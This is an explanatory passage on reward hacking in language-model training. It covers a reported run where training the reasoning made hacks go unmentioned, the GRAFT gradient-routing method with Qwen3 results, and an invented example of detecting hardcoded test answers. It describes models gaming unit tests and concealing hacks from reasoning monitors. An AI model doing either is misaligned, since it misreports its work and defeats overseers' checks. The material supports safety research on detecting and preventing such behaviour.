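Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that directly trained the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

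If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen by about 10%, while the number not mentioned would have roughly quadrupled. A team that counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, discussion of hacks stayed about constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the fall.

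This kind of pressure can arise by accident. Anthropic found that faults in its training software had caused some of its runs to train on the model's reasoning. A team should therefore check which text its reward code can access, not just which text the team intends to score. It should also keep at least one detector and one gold reference out of the reward.

### Confining what flagged responses teach

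GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), the method that Ward and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a monitor without making it part of the reward. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the starting model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Together they added about 0.7% to the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.
2. Generate responses with both adapters switched on, and score them with the usual reward.
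3. Let each unflagged response update both adapters. Let each flagged response update only the forget adapter, with a gradient twice as large.
4. Train on some other tasks with only the retain adapter switched on. These are called anchor tasks, and ideally they have no loophole.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

A flagged response keeps its full reward, so training doesn't reward the policy for avoiding the monitor. Step 3 doubles the gradient for the same reason. Without the doubling, flagged responses would be reinforced only half as strongly, which would act as a mild penalty. The optimizer also needs a small change, because it normally rescales each parameter's updates, which would cancel the doubling.

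GRAFT also changes the GRPO advantage. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest correct answer, each with a reward of 1, and one honest wrong answer with a reward of 0. GRPO would subtract the group's mean of 0.75 and give the honest answers advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The retain adapter learns only from the two honest answers, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean of the unflagged responses, 0.5, which gives them advantages of +1.15 and −1.15.

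The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained it on Countdown-Code, then also tested it on LeetCode programming problems with a similar loophole.

| Training method | Hack rate, Countdown-Code | Hack rate, LeetCode | Hidden LeetCode tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| No intervention | More than half | 63% | 20% |
| Penalty | About 26% | 39% | 26% |
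| GRAFT, but every response updates both adapters | About 22% | 24% | 29% |
| GRAFT | 2% | 10% | 31% |

GRAFT also raised the solve rate from 60% to 79% on a version of the puzzles without the loophole. The policy used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its responses while both adapters were on, so deleting the forget adapter matters. The fourth row shows that deleting an adapter isn't enough unless the monitor has directed the hacks into it. The LeetCode comparison somewhat favors GRAFT, because GRAFT's anchor tasks were LeetCode problems without the loophole.

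The undetectable kinds of hack never became common in these runs, possibly because the policy was already earning full reward from the detectable kind. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations, both with weak evidence. The forget adapter may already make undetected hacks likely, which would leave less for the retain adapter to learn, or it may absorb most of the learning from them.

In six toy tasks with a model of 135 million parameters, GRAFT reduced hacking more than penalties or filtering did. It often still helped when the monitor caught only a tenth of the hacks it could recognize. On the intended task, however, it often did worse than a penalty, perhaps because some useful learning went into the forget adapter and was removed with it. If the policy hacks every time, there are no honest successes to learn from, and GRAFT can't fix that because it doesn't change the reward.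 In one task, swapping which hacks the monitor could recognize left a hack rate of about 60%.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and a fifth of those hacks were labeled. When explicitly prompted to hack 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, the hacking rate was below about 5% for nearly every method, so the benefit in ordinary use was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

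The results are promising, but the test conditions suited the method. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, and in the reinforcement learning experiments their monitors were simple rules instead of language models. Those experiments covered only single responses, not long tasks with tools. In a variant where only half of the puzzles had a loophole, a simpler method called inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and performance. Inoculation prompting asks for or permits the hack during training and drops that instruction afterward.

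GRAFT also changes how developers monitor a run. The policy that writes the training responses is supposed to keep hacking, so its hack rate and reward curve are little help in judging the model to be released. Developers have to evaluate that model separately, with the forget adapter switched off. The adapters can hold only what the policy learns after they are added, so a team that discovers a hack halfway through an ordinary run would probably have to return to an earlier checkpoint before using GRAFT.

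### A hypothetical alarm, from detection to decision

In this invented example, a team is training a coding model for 2,000 steps on problems with unit tests. The team's detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the alarm sounds at 71 flags per 1,000 responses. The detector flags 63 per 1,000 at step 220 and 79 at step 240.

The formula for estimating a hack rate from flags gives (0.079 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 3.9%. At that rate, only about 31 of the 79 flags should be correct. The team pauses the run and reads 40 of the flagged programs. It finds 24 honest ones and 16 that check for the test inputs and return stored answers. Nearly all of the 16 were written for problems the team added at step 200. The prompts for those problems mistakenly include the tests that determine the reward.

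The team then runs a hidden test suite on all the flagged programs and on 200 of the 921 unflagged ones. The tests and another round of reading identify 31 hacks among the flagged programs and 2 in the unflagged sample, which implies about 9 among all the unflagged programs. The total is about 40, or 4% of responses. The team repeats the check on saved responses and finds hack rates of 1.8% at step 220 and 0.1% at step 200. At this pace, hacking would reach 25% of responses in about 50 steps.

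To confirm the cause, the team changes the input values in the printed tests and scores the same programs again. All 33 confirmed hacks lose their reward. Only three of the other 198 programs in the unflagged sample lose theirs, and each of the three has an ordinary bug.

Finally, the team copies the step-240 checkpoint six times. It trains three copies with the printed tests and three with hidden ones, for 20 more steps each. Together, the six runs use as much compute as 120 steps of the main run.

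| Reward | Hack rate after 20 steps | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Printed tests | 7%, 9%, 11% | 41%, 40%, 42% |
| Hidden tests | 1%, 1%, 2% | 43%, 44%, 43% |

The repair works, and the team resumes from step 200 with hidden tests. Continuing from step 240 would save 40 steps, but the policy would retain the exploit and could return to it quickly if another batch had the same fault. The team decides against a penalty so that the detector stays independent of the reward. It also searches the other environments, finds two more batches with printed tests, and removes both until someone has written hidden tests for them.

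If the alarm had come at step 1,800, going back to step 200 would have discarded 1,600 steps. It would then have been better to repair the tests in place and rescore a sample from every later checkpoint.
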